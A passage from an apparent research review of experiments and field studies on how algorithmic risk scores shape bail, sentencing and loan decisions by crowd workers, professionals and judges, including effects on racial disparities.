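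The researchers therefore had no risk estimates from the participants who made the decisions. For each defendant, they separately averaged about 18 estimates from participants who had seen the score and about 18 from participants who hadn't. They treated each average as the *perceived risk* for decision-makers in the same condition. They then used a logistic regression to relate each decision to perceived risk, whether the participant saw the score, and the interaction between the two. If the score changed only participants' risk estimates, defendants with the same perceived risk should be detained equally often whether or not participants saw it.

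| Perceived risk | Detained, no tool | Detained, tool shown | Loan rejected, no tool | Loan rejected, tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Suppose the tool lowers a defendant's perceived risk from 40% to 30%. Without the tool, the modeled chance of detention is 41.6% at a 40% risk and 28.1% at a 30% risk, so the lower risk estimate accounts for a drop of 13.5 percentage points. With the tool, the modeled chance at a 30% risk is 21.8%, and this further drop of 6.3 points comes from the change in how much weight people give to risk.

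### More sensitivity to risk before trial

The score improved pretrial predictions, raising the average grade (1 minus the Brier score) from 0.72 to 0.75. It also lowered the average risk estimate slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%. The share of defendants participants chose to detain fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, which is still high given that real courts had released all of them.

Decisions also followed perceived risk more closely when participants saw the score. Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw the score detained people less often than those who didn't when perceived risk was below about 42%, and more often when it was above that.

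With the tool, detention rates fell more for white defendants (38.7% to 35.9%) than for Black defendants (47.7% to 45.5%), so the gap between these averages grew from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper also reports a larger increase in the gap, from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but doesn't explain why the figures differ.

To isolate the effect of the change in the weight given to risk, Green and Chen fitted models of the participants' behaviour and applied them to 4,375 other defendants. The racial gap in detention would have been 5.6 percentage points if the tool had changed only the participants' estimates of risk, and it was 7.5 points with the change in weight as well. This 1.9-point increase is the paper's main pretrial result. The change in weight lowered detention for both groups, but by 4.9 points for white defendants and only 3.0 points for Black defendants. Participants rated Black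 defendants as riskier on average, so tying detention more closely to risk tends to widen the gap even if nobody treats race itself differently.

The 1.9-point increase is less certain than it looks. The simulation's decision model included race, age and criminal record as well as perceived risk, so some of the increase may come from participants responding differently to those facts. The p-value (below 0.001) comes from repeating the simulation 1,000 times with the same fitted probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much the result might vary with other participants.

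### More caution about loans

The loan tool had a much larger effect on predictions. It lowered the average estimated risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the sample's actual rate of 15.3%, and raised the average grade from 0.75 to 0.83. Participants should therefore have approved more loans, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%.

According to the regression, participants with the tool were about twice as likely as those without it to reject an applicant at the same perceived risk, across nearly the whole range of estimates they gave. In the simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in the weight participants gave to risk, the rate was 23.2%, 8.3 points higher than with better estimates alone.

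Green and Chen don't know why the tool made people more sensitive to differences in risk in bail decisions but more cautious at every level of risk in loan decisions. They suggest that people already think about risk when deciding on bail, so the tool only strengthened that habit, whereas it introduced a new concern when they were deciding on loans.

### Whether the weight really changed

Greater confidence could explain the pretrial result, since people who trust their estimates more may act on them more. Green and Chen argue that confidence can't explain the loan result, where rejections rose even for applicants with almost no perceived risk. Participants who saw a score also didn't report more confidence than those who saw none.

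It is harder to rule out that the decision-makers had different estimates in mind from the people who made predictions. Green and Chen argue against this because almost half of the loan applicants whose perceived risk fell with the tool were rejected more often with it. They reason that the tool would have had to raise the decision-makers' estimates for these applicants while lowering the predictors' estimates. But if the tool hardly affected the decision-makers, chance would also produce an almost even split. The decision-makers never had to give a percentage, and may have just rejected the riskiest-looking fifth of applicants with or without the tool. This can't be the whole explanation, because changes in perceived risk did predict changes in rejection to some extent.

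The pretrial result could also arise because scores bring people's risk estimates closer together. Suppose everyone detains defendants they rate above 50%. Without a score, estimates for one defendant range from 20% to 60% and average 40%, so some people detain him. With a score, everyone says 40% and nobody detains him. For a defendant with an average of 60%, the same narrowing would increase detention. Decisions would then follow average risk more closely without anyone changing their cut-off. Individual estimates for the same person had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but the paper doesn't report whether the tool reduced this spread. Such a reduction wouldn't explain the loan result.

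Participants' accounts don't show which explanation is right. Those who saw the tool expressed *less* support for basing decisions on risk. When asked to divide 100 points among four goals of pretrial decisions, people with the tool and people without it both gave about 30 to preventing crime through detention and about 26 to freedom. Green and Chen conclude that participants didn't notice the change in their decisions. But if one of the other explanations is right, participants' priorities may not have changed.

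### Whether more weight on risk is a mistake

*Salerno* lets judges detain people because they are dangerous, so the law could require a closer link between risk and detention. The simulated effects of the change in weight, calculated here from the paper's error rates, partly support that view for defendants.

| Effect per 1,000 people | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Needless detentions or rejections | About 32 fewer | About 66 more |
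| Violations or defaults | About 5 more | About 17 fewer |

For defendants, the change is an improvement unless one violation is more than about six times as bad as a needless detention. Many violations are only missed hearings. For loans, about four applicants who would have repaid were denied for each default prevented. A bank might accept that trade, but it is harder to defend in a programme for people who can't get affordable bank loans. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a statistical test that identifies which relative weights on the two errors make decisions with a tool better or worse than decisions without it.

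These totals leave out the wider racial gap and the people above the 42% mark, whom participants detained more often. By Stevenson and Mayson's standard, many of those detentions would be unjustified, since someone with a 60% chance of any violation has a much lower chance of committing a serious assault. Green and Chen's main objection is that a tool that changes the balance between safety and liberty, even for the better, changes public policy without a vote or debate, and officials may not notice.

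### The screen and the judge

Only participants who saw the tool were shown a risk figure, so the effect may come from how prominently the screen displayed risk rather than from the information in the score. Green and Chen expected something like this because earlier studies had found that prompting people to think about risks or losses makes them more cautious. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because no group saw a general reminder about risk without a score, or a score alongside a figure for the harm of detention. Courts would face the same effect either way, but if prominence is the cause, a different display might fix it, though Green and Chen leave open whether any display would.

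They also acknowledge that their results don't directly show how judges behave, but argue that lay experiments are still useful as an early warning because judges are susceptible to framing too. They cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a wealthier one. The experiment couldn't show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

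The direction of the shift may therefore apply to judges better than the detention rates do. Lay participants earned the same $3 whatever they decided, and nobody could blame them for a release that went wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers for whom a mistake has worse consequences, such as an audit or a public backlash, when it goes against a recommendation. A judge who releases someone with a high score could face those consequences even if the tool gives no recommendation. Judges may also have other reasons to use the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited scores to justify punitive measures, under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny.

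## Crowd workers compared with professionals in Catalonia

Green and Chen argue that experiments with lay people can give early warning about judges, but this holds only if crowd workers and officials respond to a score in similar ways. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, which gave the same task to crowd workers, data scientists and people who work in the Catalan justice system.

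### RisCanvi and the version tested

The Justice Department of Catalonia has used RisCanvi, the region's main risk assessment instrument, since 2010. RisCanvi estimates the risk of a new violent offence after release, violence in prison, self-injury and breaking the terms of prison leave. Prison staff usually complete it every six months during a sentence, filling in 43 items from the prisoner's record and from interviews. A team then makes a decision based on the items and the computed risks.

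The experiments covered only the first of these, which RisCanvi calculates from 23 of the items. Experts had chosen the original weights, which were all whole numbers. Portela and colleagues replaced them with weights from a logistic regression that predicted whether someone would return to prison within two years. They fitted it to data on 597 people released between 2010 and 2013. The new weights raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76.

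Some of the fitted model's weights have the opposite sign to those in the experts' formula. For example, a violent current offence and alcohol abuse each add three points in the experts' formula but lower the predicted risk in the fitted model. With only 597 cases, such reversals may be due to chance or to overlap between items. Either way, professionals who knew RisCanvi could have had trouble guessing why this tool rated someone high or low.

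### Eleven cases and 609 participants

Each participant first judged three practice cases and learned the outcomes. They then judged 11 more without feedback. Three of those 11 involved a return to prison. To protect privacy, the researchers built the cases by mixing the details of similar prisoners. For each case, participants read the 23 items, gave an estimate, saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own. Small control groups of crowd workers never saw the tool's estimate.

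The researchers recruited 541 crowd workers living in Catalonia through Prolific, in three rounds. They paid £7.50 an hour, plus a £1 bonus for an AUC above 0.7. The other 68 participants were 25 data scientists (14 of them students), four criminology students and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department in two groups of 25 and 14.

In the first round, some participants saw the tool's estimate as one of five risk categories, and others also saw a percentage. All later participants who saw an estimate got a category with either a percentage (the absolute scale) or a score from 0 to 10 showing how the person being assessed ranked among other prisoners (the relative scale).

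The tool's AUC on the first-round cases was only 0.61, so the team replaced two cases, which raised it to 0.75. This change suggests that all the results could depend heavily on which cases were used. With three people who returned to prison and eight who didn't, each participant's AUC is based on just 24 pairs, and ordering one more pair correctly raises it by 0.04. Recruiting more participants makes the average more precise, but only for these 11 cases.

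Another problem was that participants in the first two rounds estimated the chance of an arrest for any new crime, while the tool predicted violent reoffending. Participants in the third round and the second group of professionals answered a question worded to match the tool's outcome, and the results did not change substantially.

### Accuracy before and after seeing the score

| AUC before → after seeing the score | People | Absolute scale | Relative scale |
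|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 129 | 0.582 → 0.665 | 0.606 → 0.622 |
| Crowd workers, third round | 131 | 0.590 → 0.669 | 0.636 → 0.655 |
| Data science students | 14 | 0.652 → 0.690 | 0.589 → 0.667 |
| Working data scientists | 11 | 0.736 → 0.729 | 0.667 → 0.719 |
| Criminology students | 4 | 0.771 → 0.833 | 0.750 → 0.729 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 25 | 0.636 → 0.773 | 0.637 → 0.673 |
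| Justice professionals, second group | 14 | 0.549 → 0.701 | 0.562 → 0.594 |

In the first round, where the tool performed poorly, crowd workers improved only from 0.60 to 0.62 with categories and from 0.58 to 0.61 with percentages.

On the absolute scale, the improvement was significant for the second round of crowd workers (p below 0.01) and for the first 54 data scientists, students and professionals taken together (p = 0.019). The evidence was weaker for the second group of professionals (p = 0.076), only six of whom used that scale. No group improved significantly on the relative scale. The 54 also did significantly better than crowd workers when both had seen the score as a percentage.

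Portela and colleagues conclude that professionals outperform crowd workers, which would count against using crowd workers in their place. The first group of professionals did outperform crowd workers after seeing the score. Before seeing it, the 39 justice professionals had an average AUC of about 0.61 (calculated from the table), compared with 0.60 for the crowd workers in the second and third rounds. The better estimates before seeing the score came mainly from data scientists and the four criminology students. The second group of professionals had more experience with risk tools than anyone else in the study, but the lowest AUC before seeing the score.

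The second group was added after the 2022 preprint of the same title (Portela, Castillo and colleagues), which covered only the first two crowd rounds and the first 54 other participants. The journal version attributes the second group's low scores to its small size. This is reasonable, but the first group's high scores also come from a small sample, 25 people divided between two scales.

The gains also look smaller when compared with the control groups. Crowd workers who never saw a score had an AUC of 0.65 in both later rounds, almost as high as the 0.67 that others reached after seeing one on the absolute scale. The researchers suggest that people who expected help put less effort into their first estimates. Green and Chen, however, found that people who were going to see a score made better first estimates. Each control group had only 17 people, so its average is uncertain. The professionals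 had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement has the same explanation.

### How often people revised, and what they said

The justice professionals and criminology students changed their estimates in 37% of cases, crowd workers in 26% and data scientists in 13%. The first group's rate is surprisingly high compared with that of the veterinary radiologists, also experts, who changed fewer than 1% of their answers. Familiarity with RisCanvi may have contributed, since some of the professionals said in focus groups afterwards that they had thought they were working with the real tool, despite instructions to the contrary.

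The focus groups had 13 members, six of them professionals from the Justice Department and the rest data scientists and criminology students. The professionals didn't want a fully automated system, but they saw the tool as useful for training new staff, standardizing assessments, and checking or adjusting their own predictions in difficult cases. In the questionnaire, 48% of the professionals and criminology students chose the middle of five levels of automation, in which the system suggests an option and the expert can propose another, and 38% chose a level with more human control. The paper reports that people generally wanted less automation after the experiment, but in its own figures the preferred level rose from 3.0 to about 3.4 out of 5 for the second group of professionals.

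In their comments, professionals complained that RisCanvi's items allow only "yes", "maybe" or "no". They said that at work they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they think the person deserves. The computed risk then partly repeats the professional's own opinion. An experiment that gives everyone a finished score can't detect this, and someone comparing scores with decisions in prison records would mistake the resulting agreement for reliance on the tool.

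The professionals also considered a risk above 30% to be high, while some of the data scientists didn't consider even 50% high. The two groups could therefore agree on an estimate and still disagree about release.

### Judges sentencing a poorer and a richer defendant

The Catalan participants only made predictions, but Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 American judges with sentencing experience to choose between probation, jail and prison. This is the experiment with judges that Green and Chen cited. Each judge read one of four versions of a case about a man convicted of a drug offence. The versions differed only in whether he was a casual construction worker who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and in whether the file included risk assessment information.

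Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long extracts from the paper, gives these probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information included | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The average incarceration rate for the two defendants was about 53% with or without the risk information, but the information reversed which man was more likely to be incarcerated. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would have missed this effect.

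Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that sentencing judges have to consider both blame and risk, and that poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Judges without risk information may have treated the poorer man's circumstances as a partial excuse, while judges who had it may have treated them as a sign that he would reoffend. The same score may also have seemed more worrying when the defendant was poor. This resembles Green and Chen's finding that a score can change how laypeople weigh risk, though here the change depended on whether the defendant was poor.

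One reason for caution is that the researchers had tentatively expected no such interaction. With about 85 judges per version, each percentage could also be off by ten points, although a 30-point swing in the gap between the two men is unlikely to be chance. The researchers chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, and acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effect. A judge in court would have a fuller file and meet the people involved, so the defendant's job and the score would both stand out less.

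### Young offenders and the meaning of "high risk"

Another experiment with judges found a smaller effect. In *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, Jonnson and Viljoen (2020) had 139 judges, nearly all American, read about an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. The researchers varied whether the file described few or many risk factors, and separately whether it included a rating from a risk tool. This design separates the effect of the rating from the effect of the facts behind it, which most experiments with officials can't do.

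The rating had no significant effect on where judges would place him or on how treatable and blameworthy they thought he was. With 28 to 45 judges in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on placement. When he had many risk factors, judges who saw the rating recommended more intensive programmes and agreed with one another more.

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied what officials take a risk label to mean. Their 309 participants were mostly probation officers, and 15% were judges or magistrates. All read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whom a tool had rated low, moderate, high or very high risk. On average, they put his chance of committing another crime within a year at 17%, 37%, 51% and about 54% for those four ratings, respectively. Individual answers ranged from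 0% to 50% when he was rated low risk and from 0% to over 80% when he was rated high risk.

The risk label had no significant direct effect on whether participants would revoke the boy's probation and send him to an institution after he tested positive for marijuana. Very few wanted to, whatever the label (the average likelihood was 10.5%), so there was little room for an effect. But participants who gave higher estimates of his risk were more willing to do it. Officials who attach different numbers to the same label may therefore treat a boy quite differently.

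Participants also gave a slightly higher estimate when the boy was white (41%) than when he was Black (36%). Mallari and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction among crowd workers, and professionals answering a survey may overcorrect in the same way. The exclusions may also have affected the result, because more of those who read about a Black boy failed the question checking whether they remembered his race.

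### Professionals who distrust algorithms and use them

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, run in late 2022. The 1,019 participants included police, paralegals, lawyers, law students and judges. The researchers compared an algorithm with the people who might otherwise give the advice, rather than with no advice.

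When predicting new offences, participants used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When recommending a sentence, they used the algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, and relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Yet they were sceptical of algorithms in their written answers.

Professionals can also be selective about which scores they use. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real discussions and found that child welfare caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Most crowdsourced experiments report an average across all cases, which would hide this pattern.

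### How far crowd workers can stand in for officials

Some of the evidence from Catalonia supports using crowd workers as stand-ins for professionals in experiments. Before seeing the score, they ranked prisoners about as well as the professionals did. Both also improved more when the score was on an absolute scale. Crowd workers' AUC rose by about 0.08 on that scale and 0.02 on the relative one, while professionals' rose by about 0.14 and 0.03. The tool ranked the cases in the same order on both scales, so the difference must come from how people used the numbers. The difference isn't statistically reliable within any one group, but it appears in both crowd rounds and both groups of professionals. A crowdsourced experiment might therefore identify the better display for officials but underestimate how much they gain from it.

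Judges also share many of the mental habits that crowdsourced experiments reveal, so training evidently doesn't remove them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review vignette experiments in which judges showed anchoring, framing effects and neglect of base rates. They also describe a bail experiment in which a two-factor rule best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

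Professionals don't always pay closer attention than crowd workers, either. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people, about 40% of those they checked, for getting the boy's age, sex, race or risk level wrong. The Pennsylvania experiment excluded a larger share of its crowd workers for failing attention checks, but it used different checks.

Experiments with professionals also lack real stakes, because a judge who responds to a vignette doesn't send anyone to prison and isn't held accountable for mistakes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) suggests that a lenient recommendation makes bail judges more willing to be lenient because it reduces their liability if something goes wrong. Crowd workers and judges taking a survey don't need that protection, so both kinds of experiment could give a wrong estimate of how much officials defer to a tool.

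The strongest objection to using crowd workers is that vignettes leave out information judges have in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge works with into recorded facts that a tool can also use, relevant facts that it can't, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Vignettes contain only the recorded facts, so giving judges the same short vignette as crowd workers removes most of the advantage judges might have had. This design also assumes that judges will look at the score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges didn't use a sentencing tool and attributes this to organisational problems, including local differences in pre-sentence reports and poor communication with judges, which crowd workers don't encounter.

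Samples of professionals are also small and unusual. Jonnson and Viljoen invited 2,450 judges and could use answers from only 170 (7%), who may have been more interested in risk tools than the rest. In *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, only about 12 of the 146 participants (8.3%) were judges. Combining occupations makes a sample larger but can hide differences between them. In McPhee and colleagues' study, for example, probation staff put the risk for a typical moderate-risk youth at 38%, while judges put it at 33%. Probation officers usually write the reports that judges read.

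## What judges did when real courts introduced risk scores

Several American courts introduced risk scores in ways that let researchers isolate the scores' effect on judges' decisions. Judges changed some of their decisions, although those in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the tool. There is little sign that the changes reduced crime.

### The outcomes nobody can see

Judges often go against the advice they receive. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A researcher running a crowdsourced experiment could check every departure against the defendant's record and count the mistakes, but the records needed to do this for a court are incomplete.

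Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. We can learn from court records which of the 70 missed court or had a new arrest, but nobody knows what the 30 would have done if released. This is called the *selective labels problem* because outcomes ("labels") exist only for the people judges selected for release. Crowdsourced experiments such as Green and Chen's avoid the problem by asking participants only about defendants whom real judges had released.

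Judges may detain people for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat described in a police report. Detained people would then be more dangerous than released people with the same score. If researchers assumed that the two groups would have behaved alike, they would underestimate the judges' accuracy.

Showing the score in a random half of cases solves part of the problem. Suppose a judge detains 25 of every 100 defendants in both halves. Of the 75 released, 20 commit a violation when the judge doesn't see the score, and 17 do when the judge sees it. Because the halves were chosen at random, about the same number of people in each would have committed a violation if the judge had released everyone. With the score, the judge must therefore have detained three more people who would have committed a violation and three fewer who would not have. The researchers still don't know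 how accurate the judge was, but they know the score prevented six errors per 100 cases.

Researchers can compare a judge with a tool when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 9 of them commit a violation, while a lenient judge with similar cases releases 80 and 17 commit one. A researcher can remove from the lenient judge's 80 the 20 people the tool rates riskiest. If those 20 include 12 of the 17 violators, only 5 remain among the other 60, so the tool did better than the strict judge. If they include only 6, 11 remain, and the strict judge did better.

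Both sides in such a comparison have to release the same number of people, because any judge can reduce violations by detaining more people, without judging risk any better. The method also provides no information about the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Simulations have predicted large gains from replacing judges with algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite one in which letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. They object that most such research assumes the algorithm makes the decision, whereas real courts give the score to a judge who is free to ignore it.

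### Kentucky's advice against money bail

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not make low- and moderate-risk defendants post money bail to get out of jail.

Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform in 2018, comparing trends before and after it. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. The original study gives the four-point rise for all defendants, but in either case most of the expected increase did not happen.

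Release rates understate how much judges changed their decisions, because defendants who pay bail are released too. Albright studied the bail decisions themselves. High-risk cases came with no recommendation, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened without the reform. Judges became about 50% more likely to decide against money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases. The 2024 version of Albright's paper reports an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points.

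The risk levels already existed, and Albright estimates that judges had been using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases where they hadn't, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that such people are low-risk, so the recommendation probably did more than inform them about risk. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame if something went wrong.

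She also cites a study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by 50% after officials stopped receiving release recommendations. But the risk predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

Kentucky judges, like participants in the crowdsourced experiments, relied partly on the risk scores. The Kentucky results also resemble Green and Chen's finding that a tool can change decisions without changing people's estimates of risk, but the cause is probably different, since crowd workers didn't need protection from blame.

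### Race in Kentucky, within and between judges

The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier finding by Albright that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. This pattern resembles the disparate interactions that Green and Chen found among crowd workers.

The 2024 version of Albright's paper also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. It attributed the gap mainly to differences between judges, since those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race.

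An invented example shows how this can happen. Judge A hears 800 white and 200 Black defendants and follows the lenient recommendation in 60% of cases, regardless of race. Judge B hears 200 white and 800 Black defendants and follows it in 30%, also regardless of race. Together they give lenient bail to 54% of the white defendants and 36% of the Black defendants, an 18-point gap.

Green and Chen's participants all judged defendants from the same pool, so the racial difference in their responses could hardly have arisen this way. The Kentucky finding is in the same direction as theirs, but it doesn't confirm that individual judges respond to scores differently depending on the defendant's race. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. The abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions the racial result.

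Discretion can also narrow a racial gap. *Ghosting the Machine* cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, where call screeners referred Black and white children for investigation at less unequal rates than an algorithm alone would have. The screeners reduced the gap by considering the whole case and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. The recommendations changed at fixed cut-offs, so people with almost the same score could receive different ones.

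Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of these cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified to be recommended for diversion (a sentence other than jail or prison) were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off, where the guidelines allowed a longer sentence, were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

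Judges paid attention to the advice, but they diverted less than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended diversion. Even that figure overstates their reliance on the tool because, as in the crowdsourced experiments, people can agree with a tool without relying on it. If the recommendation changed the outcome for only about 6 in 100 people near the cut-off, most of those diverted there would have avoided incarceration without it.

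Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing people eligible for a risk score with people who were not, before and after Virginia adopted it. The total use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders didn't change. Judges shifted incarceration from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced crime if the scores improved their judgement of risk. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

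This agrees with the small or absent gains in most crowdsourced experiments, but the Virginia judges sometimes departed from the tool for a reason that crowd workers were not paid to consider. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. Judges, however, are traditionally more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the tool worsened outcomes for young defendants relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

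| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual effect | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase in young people's relative chance of incarceration by overriding the tool. Many of these overrides would count as mistakes in a prediction experiment, although the judges may have been showing leniency rather than misjudging risk. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have exaggerated how badly judges predict. According to the published version, following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

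The researchers tested two other explanations for why crime had not fallen. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the first explanation, that it had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend and so cancelled the benefit of locking them up. There was more support for the second, that the tool predicted poorly. Even a tool that the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

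A tool with a figure that low can still be useful. Suppose 30% of a group reoffend, and a tool divides the group into a safer half where 22.5% reoffend and a riskier half where 37.5% do. The tool would explain only about 2.7% of the variation in reoffending, because most of that variation is within each half. It could still help a court with limited prison space, but only if judges didn't already know who was in which half.

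For sex offences, the advice could only permit longer sentences, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths both fell after courts adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if the person reoffended. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. This explanation is untested but similar to Albright's for Kentucky.

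Black defendants had higher scores on average, but there was no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state. The estimates were too imprecise, however, to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to a low-risk label, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This harsher sentencing at the same score is the closest parallel in these field studies to Green and Chen's disparate interactions, though judges also know things about a case that might explain some of the difference.

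### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor pretrial tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect real judges' decisions. Staff calculated the scores for every case, but the judge received a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout gave the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the case number because only a clerk knew which one came next.

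In every case, judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The preliminary analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year, with 12 months of follow-up. Its main measure was whether the judge required cash or accepted a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

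| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Signature bond, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Signature bond, men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Signature bond, white defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Signature bond, non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

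The PSA barely changed the overall share of signature bonds. With this many cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a small one. Missed hearings and new crimes also hardly changed.

The calculation from the earlier example, where a court showed the score in half its cases, also applies here. A decision counts as correct if it gives a signature bond to someone who wouldn't commit a new crime under one, or a cash bond to someone who would. By this measure, the PSA raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the result is compatible with no improvement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which uses data from the same trial, also found no significant improvement in the accuracy of cash bail decisions.

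That paper also found that always following the PSA's recommendation would generally have been less accurate than the judges' own decisions, whereas in most crowdsourced experiments the tool alone beat the people. The difference may be due to what judges learned from the police and lawyers, or to how strict the recommendations were. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless a court gives great weight to preventing new crimes and missed hearings, so a tool that ranks people well can still recommend too many cash bonds.

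Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. The result for women is fragile because nearly all of the change came from non-white women. Of these women, 79% of the 81 whose judges did not see the PSA received signature bonds, compared with 92% of the 73 whose judges did. The share for white women was 79% in both groups. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences, so the trial does not support Green and Chen's racial result, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect of that kind.

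Case numbers determined which cases came with a PSA printout, so the same judge could see scores in some cases and not in others. If judges learned from the scores they had already seen, as Green and Chen's participants apparently did, the PSA would also have influenced their decisions in cases without a printout, and comparing the two groups would understate its effect.

### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

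Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered one. The tool scores people from 0 to 18 by adding up points for facts such as age, gender, prior convictions and type of offence. Judges never see the score. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission reduced the display to a small box on the sentencing form, which reads "Additional Information" if the person is low- or high-risk and "NA" otherwise. The first message is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, a fuller account of the offender's background.

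The same words therefore appear for the safest and the riskiest offenders. A judge can tell from them that an offender's predicted risk is unusual, but not whether it is high or low.

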